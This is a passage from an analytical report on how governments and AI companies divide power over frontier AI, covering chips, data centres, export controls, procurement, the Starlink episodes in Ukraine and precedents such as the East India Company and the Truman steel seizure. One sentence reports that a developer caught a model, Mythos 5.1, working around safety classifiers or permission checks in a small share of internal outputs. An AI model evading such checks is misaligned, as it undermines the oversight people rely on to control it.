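# States, Corporations and Authority over Advanced AI: The Balance of Power and the Competences It Demands

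## What governments and AI companies each control

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them, and businesses, government agencies and armed forces use them. Public money and research drove earlier advances of similar strategic importance in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, as Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, whereas the largest sources of AI innovation today are private firms. Governments still make the law, command the armed forces and police borders and markets. It remains unsettled whether governments or companies have the final say over what to build, who may use it and for what.

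### From chips to terms of use

Getting a model to its users takes a series of decisions, and no one body makes them all. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, is a convenient one to follow. (The law in what follows is American, since most of the leading developers are.)

Nvidia designs many of the chips used for advanced AI, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, and Amazon designs some of its own. These companies choose their customers within the limits of US export controls, which govern what may leave the country and who abroad may have it. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public consultation. The department has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According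 to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek still built highly competitive models, and better algorithms increasingly make up for missing hardware.

The chips need electricity on the scale of a city. One Indiana site that Anthropic uses has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, according to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (October 2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data-centre directory. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A company chooses the site, but it needs a grid connection and a permit, which a town often issues. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission put off an Amazon data centre because of unanswered questions, according to GlobeSt's *A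 New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). So a local government can obstruct data centres that the national government wants. Beyond refusing a permit, a government could cut a company off from a state-backed grid, or threaten to, as *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out.

The next step is the cloud, where a developer rents chips in someone else's data centre. In Indiana, Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Epoch AI lists the same arrangement at Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. A frontier developer may therefore depend on a rival for the computing power to train and run its models. Antitrust law is the tool most relevant to this step, since governments can use it to break up a monopoly or stop a merger. Singh and Reuel list antitrust action among the ways a state can weaken AI companies, and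 shielding companies from it among the ways a state can strengthen them.

Developers have nearly complete control over training. Anthropic chose Fable 5's size, design, data and training methods and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, disclosed none of them. Congress could require outside safety evaluations. Courts can also rule on training after the fact, in lawsuits over the data, such as the one *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI.

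Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and change the model, so a developer's choice to guard or publish the weights affects who controls the model later. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. A control on weights alone would mainly restrict the developer's foreign employees, since US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A Biden-era rule would have covered some weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the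 Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and a government cannot recover them by issuing an order to the developer.

A developer's own staff use a model before customers do, and outsiders learn about this internal use mostly from what the company publishes. Anthropic reported that it had caught a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use. Apart from the export rule on foreign employees, the federal government has little authority over how a company uses its models internally.

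The developer then decides when to release the model, to whom and with what protections. For example, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. On average, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described its pre-deployment evaluations in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

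At this step the government can invite developers to share a model early, and it can again use export controls, though that power is disputed. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before it goes to other trusted partners. The order expressly authorises no licensing requirement, so developers can decline. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, identifies this as a gap. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw both models. It is doubtful, however, whether using a model on someone else's server counts as an "export". Rozenshtein notes that the rules have not traditionally covered foreign access to American online software, which is why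 the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them.

Finally, developers set the terms of use by writing usage restrictions into contracts and training models to refuse certain requests. A government faces these limits as a customer. It can bargain, buy elsewhere or declare the supplier a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in early 2026.

### Tools that reach the whole chain

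Legislation is the government's most far-reaching tool, and some measures require it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory licence for new models would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The June order invoked no existing law. Courts could still strike down a new statute. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US constitution protects. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room for federal rules on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

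A government can use its own purchasing to set conditions on AI companies without passing a new statute. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three ways a voluntary review of AI models can become a requirement. Congress can write a purchasing standard, the White House can turn an executive order into contract rules, or a single agency can favour bidders whose models have gone through the review. FedRAMP, a cloud-security programme, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a condition of selling cloud services to them, and later entered statute. A 2026 Department of Energy clause on AI also binds subcontractors at every tier, so a developer can come under federal conditions without signing a federal contract. Procurement gives the government less leverage over a company that can do without federal business, both directly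 and through its customers.

Emergency powers let a president act without waiting for Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the government to put its own national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, which could in principle cover chips or cloud capacity. The Harvard Law Review essay also considers sanctions law, which generally depends on an emergency with a foreign source, but neither law was written with hosted AI models in mind.

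The government does not direct the courts as it does the other tools. Courts can enforce its orders, but they can also block its actions, as one temporarily did with the supply chain designation. However, they act only when someone sues, and they rule on whether an action is legal, not on whether a model is safe.

### Power and authority

Power is the ability to bring about a result, while authority is the recognised right to make a binding decision. Singh and Reuel quote the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. His definition does not depend on whether anyone accepts their right to do so.

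The Commerce Department claimed the authority to order the June withdrawal, on legal grounds that lawyers still dispute, but only Anthropic could switch the models off. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, it switched them off for everyone, which went further than the order. Chesterman (2026) argues more generally in *Architecture Without an Architect* that states still matter, but their authority no longer matches the sources of power over AI, because private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

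Companies do have authority of a kind. Property and contract law give Anthropic a recognised right to decide what it sells and on what terms. But that right comes from a legal system that the state can change, and no company has an equivalent right over the state. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, observe that states recognise only one another as legitimate political authorities. A technology company may be richer than most countries, yet it cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. They also cite historical work showing that states have kept up their claim to ultimate authority for more than three centuries while their actual control rose and fell. Companies could therefore gain a great deal of power over AI while formal authority stayed exactly where it was. (Ian Bremmer's "technopolar" thesis, that technology companies now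 rival states, is mostly a claim about power.)

Power itself comes in several forms. Srivastava and Bullock, building on the political theorist Steven Lukes, distinguish three.

| Kind of power | How it works | A state example | A company example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Direct action or pressure that others can observe | An army deploys autonomous weapons | An employer monitors its workers with AI |
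| Structural | A position on which others depend | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips | A few large firms hold most of the computing power that the best models need |
| Discursive | Influence over what people believe and want | A government generates propaganda fitted to each reader | A company makes asking a chatbot seem the normal way to find things out |

Actors usually combine these kinds of power. A developer that lobbies against a bill uses instrumental power, but legislators listen partly because the economy depends on its products, and those who already believe that regulation means losing to China are easier to persuade. Unlike lobbying budgets and market shares, influence over beliefs mostly leaves no records, as Srivastava and Bullock warn, so any tally of each side's resources will tend to miss it.

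### Three competences and what they are supposed to do

Having a tool and using it well are different things, and three competences bear on the difference.

Technical competence is the ability to understand, test and operate AI systems well enough to judge claims about them. The claim here is that a government that cannot judge a model must rely on its maker. There is some reason to believe this. Tillipman reports that agency buyers generally lack the expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information needed to assess a frontier model's cyber abilities. Hiring private experts can help, but controlling them is difficult. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that the more capable a state's private experts are, the harder they are to control, and that tighter control reduces the benefit of their skill. They describe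 the United States as having moved between collaboration, light rules, in-house capacity and strict rules without settling on any of them. The claim that governments must rely on developers would be wrong if governments with weak technical staff regularly caught developers' errors in other ways, such as through independent evaluators.

Strategic foresight is the practice of preparing for several possible futures through forecasts, scenarios and exercises. The case for it is that a government taken by surprise improvises. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketched four futures, including one in which American companies lead and one in which the US government takes over, and urged governments to develop forecasting tools and wargames with industry. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House, which had begun by freeing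 AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper after an Anthropic model proved extraordinarily good at finding security flaws. When the restriction on Fable 5 came in June, the country had no clear public process for imposing one, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. This looks like improvisation after a surprise, but the Just Security article offers another possible explanation, that this administration prefers broad discretion to fixed procedure. If so, better forecasts would have changed little.

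Ethical responsibility is the duty to answer for one's use of power over AI, together with the arrangements that enforce that duty. The claim is that decision-makers who answer to nobody lose the consent on which their authority rests. It applies to both companies and governments. Srivastava and Bullock describe large AI companies as operating without public accountability. Tillipman objects that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency classify a model against a secret threshold, and that the order itself gives no right to challenge the decision. Rozenshtein recounts that shortly before the withdrawal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for both a government power to block dangerous models and protection against its arbitrary use. The claim about consent is probably the hardest of the three to test, because consent can take years to disappear, and people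 may keep using a product or obeying a government long after they have stopped trusting it.

### Kinds of evidence

Political theory can describe who might end up with authority over AI and how, but it cannot establish which outcome will occur. Historical precedents show what governments did about earlier strategic technologies, and their value depends on how closely those technologies resemble AI. Figures for money, chips and skilled staff indicate what each side could do, but not much about whether it would. The two American confrontations of 2026, one over military use and the other over release, are better evidence of who gives way under pressure. However, both centre on one company and one administration, and much of the detail comes from the parties themselves. Comparison with China, Europe and other countries helps to distinguish general patterns from American ones. The record of each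 competence bears most directly on the three causal claims, but a government that is short of engineers is often short of money and political support too, so it is hard to tell which shortage caused the problem.

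## Theories of where authority will settle

Political theorists and commentators hold four main views about who will have the final say. Some argue that companies are gaining on states, others that states will remain dominant, and others that the two are merging. A fourth view is that companies gain authority partly by persuading people that nobody else is fit to hold it. Much of this work concerns currencies, payment networks and social media, so each argument needs checking before it is applied to AI. The usual test case is Starlink, a satellite internet service whose owner ended up making decisions about a war. The facts of that case need setting out first, because the writer of the best-known account has withdrawn it.

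### What happened with Starlink

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns Starlink and sent terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to rely on them for communications, drone flights and aiming artillery. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals from SpaceX and donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany, according to *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in The Asian Age.

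On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The boats lost their Starlink connection on the way. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, which would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then corrected himself in a post, quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, saying that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea but it did not.

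Some Ukrainians who took part still disagree. They told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that the link went dead 70 kilometres from the target because Musk had switched it off, according to the summary in Euromaidan Press' *UP*. Their testimony is good evidence that the link failed but much weaker evidence of why, because the operators on shore would see the same sudden loss of signal whether the boat had left the covered area or somebody had cut its coverage. SpaceX's coverage records for that night would probably show which happened.

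Musk later also cited US sanctions on Russia, which he said barred service in Crimea without government approval. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether this was true but had received no reply by publication. Musk added that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to switch the service on, but that none came. Accounts differ on exactly how the connection was denied, but both sides agree that Ukraine wanted it for an attack and that Musk would not provide it.

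A less famous episode near Kherson two weeks later was more serious, if the reporting is right. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that Musk ordered a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection, artillery struggled to find its targets, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, according to a Ukrainian military official. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or how long the outage lasted.

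In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent it. AI developers do something similar with usage restrictions.

Governments were more involved in two later episodes. In February 2025, American negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's minerals raised the possibility of cutting off its Starlink service, according to three sources in Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals*. The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* notes that Musk denied the report. A year later, Ukraine and SpaceX agreed on a list of verified terminals and blocked the rest, including those Russian troops had obtained on the black market. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, according to The Insider's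 *No connection*, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already hurting Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. TechSpot reports that Musk publicly asked to be told "if more needs to be done".

### Companies gain on states

In *The Retreat of the State*, the political economist Susan Strange (1996) made the classic case that states are losing authority. She argued that it belongs more and more to whoever can bring about or shape outcomes in the world economy, which is often not a government. *Full Archive*, a catalogue of her work, lists her three reasons: war and security matter less than they did, states cannot control the value of their currencies, and people no longer trust states to provide welfare. Besides companies, her book covers mafias, international bureaucrats and the big accounting firms among those gaining authority.

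Strange uses "authority" mostly to mean what the first section called power, so she could be right about who shapes outcomes even if states keep their full recognised right to decide. Her point about war has held up poorly, because security is once again a central concern of governments. But the return of war has made the state more dependent as well as more important, since Ukraine's army has relied on a private company's network to fight.

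Strange held that governments are losing power and that their growing intervention in people's lives hides this. If so, both deregulation and new regulation are consistent with her thesis, and counting laws will not test it. A test would have to examine whether intervention changes what companies do when obeying is expensive.

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, applied a similar argument to technology companies in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021). In his summary of it, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that a handful of companies own the infrastructure on which societies run. They also built cyberspace and write its rules, states have limited power there, and more and more of life is moving into it. He concludes that these companies are sovereign over digital space and will gain influence as it grows. His main evidence is that after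 the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped the social network Parler, with no government telling them to.

Bremmer sorted companies into globalists, which want states to leave them alone; nationalists, which serve their home state; and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to replace the state. He also suggested that companies might displace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order, that states might reassert control over a divided internet in a technological cold war, or that state dominance might give way altogether to an order led by technology companies. In "The AI Power Paradox" (2023), he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, extended the argument to AI. Srivastava and Bullock quote their claim that big technology companies have in effect become independent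 sovereigns in the digital realms they created.

The premise about cyberspace fits AI worse than it fitted social media, because the chips, power and sites behind a frontier model are all within some government's reach. Bremmer largely accepts this in the 2021 summary, where he observes that corporations are created by law and that their servers, money and staff are on state territory, so states have ways to restrain them. The remaining claim is that states will fail to act or will act too late. Bremmer made this claim strongly in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, writing that no government could move fast enough to rein in AI companies and that any rules would be out of date on arrival. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to get Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, which counts against this claim. Still, a temporary withdrawal is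 much easier to achieve than lasting supervision.

As a set, the three futures can hardly be wrong, because they include both a win for states and a win for companies. The narrower claim that companies are gaining power can be tested. It would be doubtful if governments regularly overruled the largest companies on matters they cared about, and the companies complied without moving abroad or getting the decision reversed.

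On Starlink, Bremmer writes that Musk single-handedly altered the course of a war, and that even the Pentagon could not change his mind about Crimea. No Ukrainian official could overrule Musk. When they tried to get the boats reconnected, they were told that Starlink was a private company and nobody could pressure it. But the effect on the war was smaller than Bremmer suggests. Ukraine fitted its boats with several independent communication channels and hit the Russian flagship *Admiral Makarov* on 29 October, six weeks after the failed attack. It also eventually took Beryslav and Kherson. By Musk's account, no American order ever came, so the company was not defying the one government with legal power over it, and that government may have been content to let him decide.

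### States stay on top

The international relations scholar Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer that states were more likely to prevail. In a passage that Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces, he argued that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups want a security and autonomy that only self-government can give them. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* adds that governments can restrict technology companies or break them up, a power no company has over a government, and that Facebook was not going to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army.

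One argument for state authority is that companies depend on states. Companies have no territory, courts or armed forces of their own, and without courts they could not enforce contracts or secure their property. On this view, states can change the terms on which companies hold whatever power they have.

This seems right about formal authority, though it is less informative about who can get what they want. Soldiers can occupy a data centre, but they need the company's engineers to run the models inside.

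Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a more precise mechanism, which they call weaponised interdependence. Global networks for money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, a few points that carry a great deal of traffic. Private companies often run these hubs, but each hub lies within some state's jurisdiction. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). On this view, a private network extends the state's reach, provided the state has jurisdiction over the hub and the domestic laws and agencies to compel the company that runs it.

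"Weaponized Interdependence" compares two networks. In financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies had jurisdiction and suitable institutions, so they could both monitor other countries' use of the network and shut them out. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to shut other countries out, so it could only monitor. The theory therefore implies that states will fail where they lack the right institutions, which makes it easier to test than the general claim that states are strong.

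It also implies that American control should be firm over chips but patchy and disputed over hosted models, which is roughly what has happened so far. Chesterman places the chokepoints of frontier AI (compute, cloud services, model development and deployment) in a few firms within a few jurisdictions. The United States has jurisdiction over many of them, but its laws are much clearer for chips than for models that customers use over the internet. Even where a state has the means of control, it may not use them consistently. The Biden-era controls on model weights did not outlast the administration that adopted them.

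In the Starlink case, the theory distinguishes between the United States, which had jurisdiction over SpaceX, and Ukraine, which did not. Bremmer's account treats them alike. So "states stay on top" may hold for the United States but not for Ukraine, and most governments are in Ukraine's position. The reported threat over minerals is a clear example of a chokepoint, with one government using a private company's network to press another. The Kherson shutdown fits less well, because no government is known to have ordered it, and Ukrainian officials who called their Pentagon counterparts in a panic got few explanations.

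Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as "an actor" exploiting its position in a network for a bargaining advantage, a definition that could include companies. Musk's refusal over Crimea does not quite fit, because he wasn't bargaining for anything. His quarrel with President Trump in 2025 comes closer. Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. NASA's lawyers had to consider whether this amounted to notice of termination. Musk then withdrew the threat, possibly because SpaceX held about $22 billion in US government contracts at the time.

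The theory would be most damaged if a home government gave a frontier developer a lawful, direct order on something important and failed to make it comply. In most cases, however, no government gave an order. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on Strange and on Farrell and Newman to explain why. Strong companies add to a state's power abroad, so a state often does better by relying on them than by restraining them. A government may therefore leave a means of restraining companies unused for decades and still be able to use it, but a government that has lost that ability will look the same until it tries.

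### States and companies merge

Governments and companies may have no contest to win if governments gain from strong companies and companies gain from friendly governments. By 2025, Bremmer had moved close to this view in "The Technopolar Paradox". He argues that AI and other frontier technologies cannot reach full scale without state support, and that rivalry between great powers has raised the rewards of controlling the state. Technology leaders who once hoped to escape government have therefore begun trying to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping powers over federal agencies. Trade barriers hurt companies that depended on open markets, such as Apple and Tesla, while Microsoft and Palantir benefited from their ties to Washington. Bremmer expects a messy hybrid with two poles, an America in which a few companies shape public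 policy and a China in which the state directs them. He worries that an elite that fuses state and corporate power would face fewer checks than either a government or a company does alone.

Srivastava and Bullock also see public and private power as entangled, but they are less alarmed. They distinguish sovereignty as an institution (a status states reserve for one another) from sovereignty as a practice (the everyday work of governing, which states often do through companies). For example, governments relied on Apple's and Google's operating systems to trace Covid infections. The European Union treats American technology companies as a threat to its "digital sovereignty" but also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". On this view, a state can work with companies without becoming less sovereign, because sovereign power can have private as well as public sources.

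The two accounts diverge when the partners disagree, because one of them then has to give way. Musk's time in government is an awkward example for Bremmer. Musk's powers over federal agencies came with a role the president gave him, and he held it only briefly, so any capture was short-lived. The episode fits mutual dependence better, because he and Trump could each still threaten the other with serious harm after their break.

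The 2026 list of verified terminals is the best Starlink example for the merging view. SpaceX controlled the network, Ukraine needed its own terminals to keep working, and blocking unlisted terminals required the two to cooperate. But because both wanted the same outcome, the case does not show what would have happened if SpaceX had refused. The evidence for that comes from the earlier Crimea case, in which SpaceX refused and the boats drifted ashore.

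"Entanglement" could also describe nearly any relationship between a government and a large company. To be useful, the thesis has to rule something out, most naturally a lasting separation between the two. It would then be wrong if a government built and ran frontier models with its own staff and machines, or if a developer kept growing after losing its home government's contracts and goodwill.

### Authority made by talk

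These accounts all assume that people already know who is competent to govern AI. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that companies help to create that belief. The paper uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed picture of a good future that technology will bring. Such a picture tends to make some institution look like the natural guardian of that future. Scholars first used the idea to study states, but Barkett applies it to two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and finds the same four moves in both.

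- **Self-exemption.** The author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to forecast the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- **Inevitability.** Altman puts AI at the end of a series that runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry, so that a string of investment decisions looks like the next stage of history.
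- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The author admits a risk and then folds it into the hopeful story. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. "We" slides from humanity to the company and back, and the future on offer seems to need the company to bring it about.

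OpenAI and Anthropic compete and so have reason to sound different, but they sound alike. Barkett takes this as a sign that their rhetorical moves come from the position the companies occupy, regardless of the character of the two men, and concludes that such essays help produce the authority they seem only to express. Barkett connects this to Ferretti's (2021) argument that governments have left too much of AI governance to self-regulation because companies have presented themselves as the only ones who know enough to do it responsibly.

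Ferretti's point seems plausible to me as a description of what companies want governments to think, and Barkett's close reading is good evidence of how two chief executives write, but neither shows that anyone was persuaded.

Barkett describes the essays as attempts to win authority and offers no evidence on how audiences received them. A simpler explanation, which Barkett considers, is that executives in an expensive and politically exposed industry write this way to reassure investors and regulators. Barkett replies that writing such essays also shapes what the companies take their interests to be. That may be true, but two essays of the same kind from the same few weeks are not enough to distinguish between the explanations. Comparing them with essays by the heads of drug or energy companies would help, because if the same four moves appeared there, they would probably be features of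 the genre.

Ferretti's argument is easier to check, because it implies that governments with their own experts will defer to companies less. It would be weakened if those governments deferred just as much, or if officials who openly distrusted the companies' claims still left them in charge. Amodei's request in 2026 for a government power to block dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies present themselves as the only competent governors. Asking for regulation may be another way to look responsible, but if asking for oversight and resisting it both count as bids for authority, it is hard to see what a company could do that would not count as one.

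Persuasion can explain only part of the Starlink case. Musk presented his refusal to connect Ukraine's boats as a way of preventing a wider war. Isaacson thought he was probably right, while Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that civilians and children were dying as a result. The boats had no connection whether or not Musk persuaded anyone. Persuasion probably matters more afterwards, when governments decide whether to let one person keep that kind of control.

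### Whether authority will settle at all

All four answers assume that authority will settle somewhere. Chesterman's essay gives some reason to doubt this. Reviewing a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" and asks who "we" are. States and companies hold different kinds of power, want different things and have no common plan. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to making their technology laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Strange ended her book with a similar uncertainty, using the image of Pinocchio, who becomes a real boy and finds he has no strings to guide him.

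It is also unclear how far the Starlink case applies to AI. In 2022 Ukraine had no comparable service available, whereas a customer refused by one frontier developer can often go to another. This weakens any single developer's leverage over customers, unless all the developers refuse the same thing or one pulls far ahead.

Theory can help identify which facts would matter, but it can't establish them. For example, Reuters could not determine whether anyone at the White House or the Pentagon spoke to Musk about the shutdown at Kherson in the autumn of 2022. If officials knew and did not intervene, a state let a company make a decision the state could have made itself. If they didn't know, a private citizen changed the course of a battle with no government supervising him. Bremmer's early thesis and Farrell and Newman's would each be considerably stronger or weaker depending on the answer.

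## Historical precedents and the dispute over public ownership

Theories about who will control AI differ on whether a government that has left companies alone for years can still overrule them. Governments have previously tried to overrule businesses they had come to depend on. The five cases below are famous, and people remember takeovers better than decisions to leave a company alone, so the cases are a poor guide to how often states step in. They are more useful for understanding how a takeover works, who pays for it and why governments later give control back.

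### The East India Company

The English East India Company started in 1600 as a trading firm with a royal charter and ended up governing much of India. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, whereas no AI company has a comparable army.

At first the British government mainly wanted a share of the East India Company's money. From 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, but by 1772 it was short of cash and asking for a loan. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal and obliged the directors to show ministers their political correspondence. In 1784 Parliament added a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's government of India. When it renewed the charter in 1813, it ended most of the company's trading monopoly, and at the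 next renewal in 1833 it ended all the company's trade. Parliament transferred India to the Crown only in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's troops.

That was 85 years after the first Act. The shareholders did well, drawing a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% from Indian revenues until the government bought them out in 1874. The charter also made Parliament's work easier because it expired every twenty years, which let Parliament change the terms without seizing anything. American AI companies have no such expiring charter.

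### Railways and telephones in the First World War

In late 1917 the American railways could not cope with wartime traffic. President Woodrow Wilson took control of them in December under the Army Appropriations Act of 1916, which, according to the National Constitution Center, let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Congress ratified the takeover the following March and set the owners' compensation at their average operating income for the previous three years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*. Financial History (2024) puts the total payment at just over $1 billion. It adds that Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who ran the system, understood that the government could not direct more than two million railway workers on its own.

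The government returned the railways on 1 March 1920, almost sixteen months after the armistice, and guaranteed their profits for another six months. According to another encyclopedia entry, *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, the railways ran efficiently under federal control and benefited from the investment.

The telephone takeover went worse. Congress authorised it in July 1918, and Wilson put the network under his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had wanted telephones inside the Post Office since well before the war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. The fighting stopped less than four months later, but Burleson kept the network and raised long-distance rates by roughly 20% in January 1919. The Supreme Court upheld the takeover, but the public turned against it, and the government returned the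 network to its owners on 1 August 1919.

Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, argue that Burleson's policy of merging telephone companies was a significant reason AT&T, the largest of them, regained its monopoly. If they are right, a year of government control left the dominant company stronger than before. They also see the decision to return the network as a sign of how hard it is for governments to oversee an industry that, like frontier AI today, needs heavy investment and has quickly changing technology.

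### The bomb

The Manhattan Project is probably the most often cited precedent, but it was not a nationalisation, because there was no private bomb industry to take over. The US Army ran the project from 1942, the government paid about $2 billion for it, and companies such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the plants, laboratories and staff to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel and made information about weapons secret by default. Congress later allowed companies to own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

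Mark and Scher recount in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that before the government demanded secrecy, physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany. One withheld result indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher consider the 1946 Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. However, they warn that courts would presume such classification unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

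### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The companies' presidents were to stay on and run the mills for the government. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief, since no statute authorised the seizure.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947. The government gave the mills back after eight weeks, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

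The courts probably treated Wilson and Truman differently mainly because Wilson had a statute and Truman did not. An American president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore need an existing statute that covers the takeover or a new one.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued the State Department. A federal district court agreed that the licensing rules restrained his speech in advance. Mark and Scher note that the appeals court's reasoning did not extend to object code, the form of a program that machines read, and that the case never became binding precedent. They think the constitution probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights.

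The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. Lawsuits were part of the reason, but foreign companies were also selling comparable products, and American companies complained of losing business to them. The government kept its legal power over exports, but using it was causing more trouble and achieving less.

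### What a government can take

Nationalisation can mean much less than buying a company outright. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

| Form | What the government gets | American example | Who runs the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | A percentage of certain sales | Nvidia's and AMD's sales of AI chips to China | The company |
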